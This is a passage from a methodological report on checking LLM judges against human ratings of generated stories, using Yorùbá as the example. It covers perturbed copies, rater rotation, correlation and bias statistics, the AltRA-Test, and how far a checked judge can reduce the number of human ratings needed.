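The team could collect 200 stories by having eight models each write one story on each of 25 subjects. The models should range from weak to strong so that the stories include both bad and good writing. But a few terrible stories alone can produce a high correlation, so the team should also report the correlation among stories by the strongest models and among stories by the same model. These figures matter more than the overall correlation if the judge will mostly score good stories in practice.

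Stories by weak models tend to be bad in every way at once. A judge that notices only grammar could then get a high correlation on coherence and cultural relevance too. To find out, the team could add 60 altered copies of stories from the set:

- Twenty have their events in the wrong order.
- Twenty have grammatical errors.
- Twenty have one custom changed, as when a family breaks the Ramadan fast at noon.

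Each change should mainly lower one score. If a wrong custom lowers the judge's fluency score as much as its cultural relevance score, the judge isn't separating the two. Scores for the altered copies should stay out of the main correlation, since they would inflate it.

### How many raters

Researchers disagree about whether to spend a fixed budget on more texts or on more ratings of each text. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that system rankings were more stable when one person rated each document than when two people rated each of half as many documents. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that studies need more raters when the analysis accounts for each rater's habits across texts, such as strictness. For one set of safety ratings, the best number of raters per item rose from 40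 to 100.

The first result concerns ranking systems, where errors in single ratings largely cancel out. Checking a judge on individual stories requires at least two human ratings for some stories to measure the human–human correlation. Three ratings per story are a reasonable compromise. If two raters correlate at 0.3, the average of three ratings has a reliability of 0.56, and a perfect judge could reach a correlation of 0.75 with that average. With one rating per story, it could reach only 0.55.

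The same three people need not rate every story. Six raters can form 20 different groups of three. If each group rates ten of the 200 stories, every rater scores 100 stories and every pair of raters has 40 in common. When separate groups rate separate batches, each group's habits add to the differences between batches, a problem that *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* identifies. Rotating the raters avoids this. Each altered copy can go to the three raters who did not see the original.

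Six raters can still be unrepresentative, as the two young women who rated the AmaXhosa stories may have been. The Yorùbá team should recruit people of different ages, sexes and regions, and have them practise on a few stories outside the test.

### What to calculate

For fluency, coherence and cultural relevance separately, the team should report:

| Result | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Human–human correlation | How consistently people rank the stories |
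| Story-level correlation, with an interval | How well the judge ranks single stories |
| The same, within each writer model | Whether the judge does more than recognise good and bad writers |
| System-level correlation, with an interval | How well the judge ranks the writer models |
| Score bias, with an interval | Whether the judge scores too high or too low |

Stories on the same subject are not independent, so the team should calculate the intervals by resampling whole subjects instead of using Fisher's formula. With two hundred stories, the team could measure the score bias, which is the average gap between the judge's score and the human average, fairly precisely. If that gap has a standard deviation of two points across stories, the margin of error is about 0.3 points. The system-level correlation would be much less certain. With eight writer models, even a value of 0.9 has an interval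 of about 0.53 to 0.98.

A study should measure a judge's agreement with human raters the same way it measures the raters' agreement with each other. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, probably because the study compared the judge with an average of three ratings but compared people in pairs. It would be fairer to compare each rater with the average of the other two, and the judge with those same averages.

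*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) turns this comparison into a formal test of whether a judge can replace one human rater. The test draws a random sample of items with three human ratings each and calculates Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one rating of each item with the judge's score and recalculates alpha. It repeats this many times, and the judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement by less than 10 per cent in at least 95 per cent of the samples. In simulations, the test accepted 88 per cent of the judges that were more accurate than the human raters when it used 100 items, and 98 per cent when it used 200. It accepted fewer than 5 per cent of the less accurate judges.

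With a standard prompt, 18 models tested on 20 real datasets passed in only 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset. The test's margin grows as people disagree more, so a judge that scores at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The two Egyptian raters' fluency scores for English stories had a correlation of 0.0, so their alpha could be that high only by chance, and a pass on those stories would mean nothing.

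### The case against heavy validation

Few teams collect this much data, and some have good reasons not to. Human rating is expensive, raters for some languages are hard to find, and judges may rank models accurately enough without human ratings.

The cost is moderate for one language. The 260 stories, including the altered copies, need 780 ratings, which would take 65 hours at the Indian study's pace of about five minutes per judgment. The work would cost $910 to $1,950 at the $14 to $30 an hour that Hada and colleagues report as starting pay, or less than $100 at the 10 rupees per judgment that Watts and colleagues paid. But a project in 30 languages would need nearly 2,000 hours.

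Human ratings collected for a check can also improve the final results. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes scoring every text with the judge and a random sample with people. The judge's scores predict the human rating of every text, and the sample shows how far to correct the average prediction. The method estimates an average without bias even if the judge is poor, but a poor judge saves little work. If n* is the number of human ratings that would give the desired precision without a judge, N is the number of texts the judge scores, and n is the number of human ratings still needed, then

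$$\frac{1}{n^*} = \frac{1}{N}\left[1 + \frac{N-n}{n}\,(1-r^2)\right]$$

For the precision of 200 human ratings, with 2,000 stories scored by the judge, the formula gives:

| Judge–human correlation | Human ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 184 |
| 0.5 | 154 |
| 0.7 | 108 |
| 0.9 | 42 |

A judge with a correlation of 0.5 can reduce the number of human ratings needed by at most a quarter, however many stories it scores. A team that replaces all its human ratings relies on the judge far more than that correlation justifies.

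A shortage of raters better justifies a small check than no check. Three people rating fifty stories could still reveal that a judge's scores are useless or reversed. Other models are a poor substitute for human raters. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested how well models check sentence pairs in which one sentence should be acceptable and the other not. A panel of three native speakers did better than every model on both datasets.

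The argument about ranking has some support. In the Indian study, the average Kendall correlation between GPT-4's rankings of the models and the human rankings was 0.76 with paired comparisons and 0.65 with single scores. In Marathi, the rankings correlated at 0.82 even though GPT-4's agreement with people on individual pairs was very low. The models ranged from GPT-4o to small ones with little training in Indian languages, which made them easier to rank. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that such a mix can raise the correlation even if the judge can't separate the best systems, which are often the ones researchers want to compare.

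*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested the argument directly. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers on which users had already voted. The judges' verdicts agreed weakly with the votes (median kappa 0.22), partly because each pair had only one vote. The Kendall correlations between the judges' rankings of the nine chatbots and the users' ranking were 0.89, 0.89, 0.67, 0.67 and 0.17. Some judges were therefore good enough for ranking, but identifying them required the human votes.

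With 25 verdicts, the two best judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, reliably identified the users' favourite in 22 of 23 pairs of chatbots, while eight of the pairs needed at least 50 human votes. A good judge can save a lot of work once it has been checked. Requiring a second judge to agree with the first was less useful. The two best judges made the same single mistake, and when either had to agree with the worst judge, GPT-6 Luna, only eight of the 23 comparisons produced a conclusion.

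### Usable low correlations and misleading high ones

A low correlation is no reason to reject a judge if people agree with each other just as little. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a judge and an expert labelled how chatbots responded to disagreement, and their kappa was only 0.52, but the kappa between two experts was just 0.54. The design also required little expert labelling, since one expert labelled 320 responses and the second labelled 100 of them.

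Such a judge can also be usable for a limited purpose. If nearly all the Yorùbá stories are good, it may correlate weakly with the raters but still give low scores to the altered copies. The team could then use it to filter out broken stories, though not to choose the best one. Even a negative correlation can be useful, because Kim's formula squares r. A stable correlation of −0.6 would reduce the number of human ratings from 200 to 133, more than a correlation of 0.5 would. But the team would have to be confident that the reversal also held for unrated stories, and the Egyptian result, which comes from two raters and an unknown number of stories, doesn't justify that confidence.

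High correlations are most misleading when a team needs a fixed cutoff. *Judge's Verdict* tested 54 judges. Of these, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with people, but only 27 of them also matched people's actual scores about as well as people matched each other's. The problem can be worse across languages. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* tested reward models, which are trained to output a score, on the same answers in 23 languages. One model picked the better of two answers 93 per cent of the time in English and 87 per cent in Ukrainian, but with the same cutoff for both languages, it accepted 23 per cent of the English answers and 67 per cent of the Ukrainian ones. A team that filtered stories this way could keep far more bad ones in Ukrainian and would not be able to tell from the correlation in each language.

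Correcting the scores requires similar care. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human labels to remove the judge's bias from an average result. But *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a correction calculated for one writer model may be wrong for another, and that even a small remaining bias can lead to the wrong winner when two models are close. The half-point gains in coherence that Tonga and colleagues found are small enough for such a bias to matter.

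A check also applies only to the judge and prompt tested. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* recommends validating both in each language before use. A team that switches to a newer model can repeat the check at almost no cost by having the model score the same 260 stories and comparing its scores with the existing human ratings.
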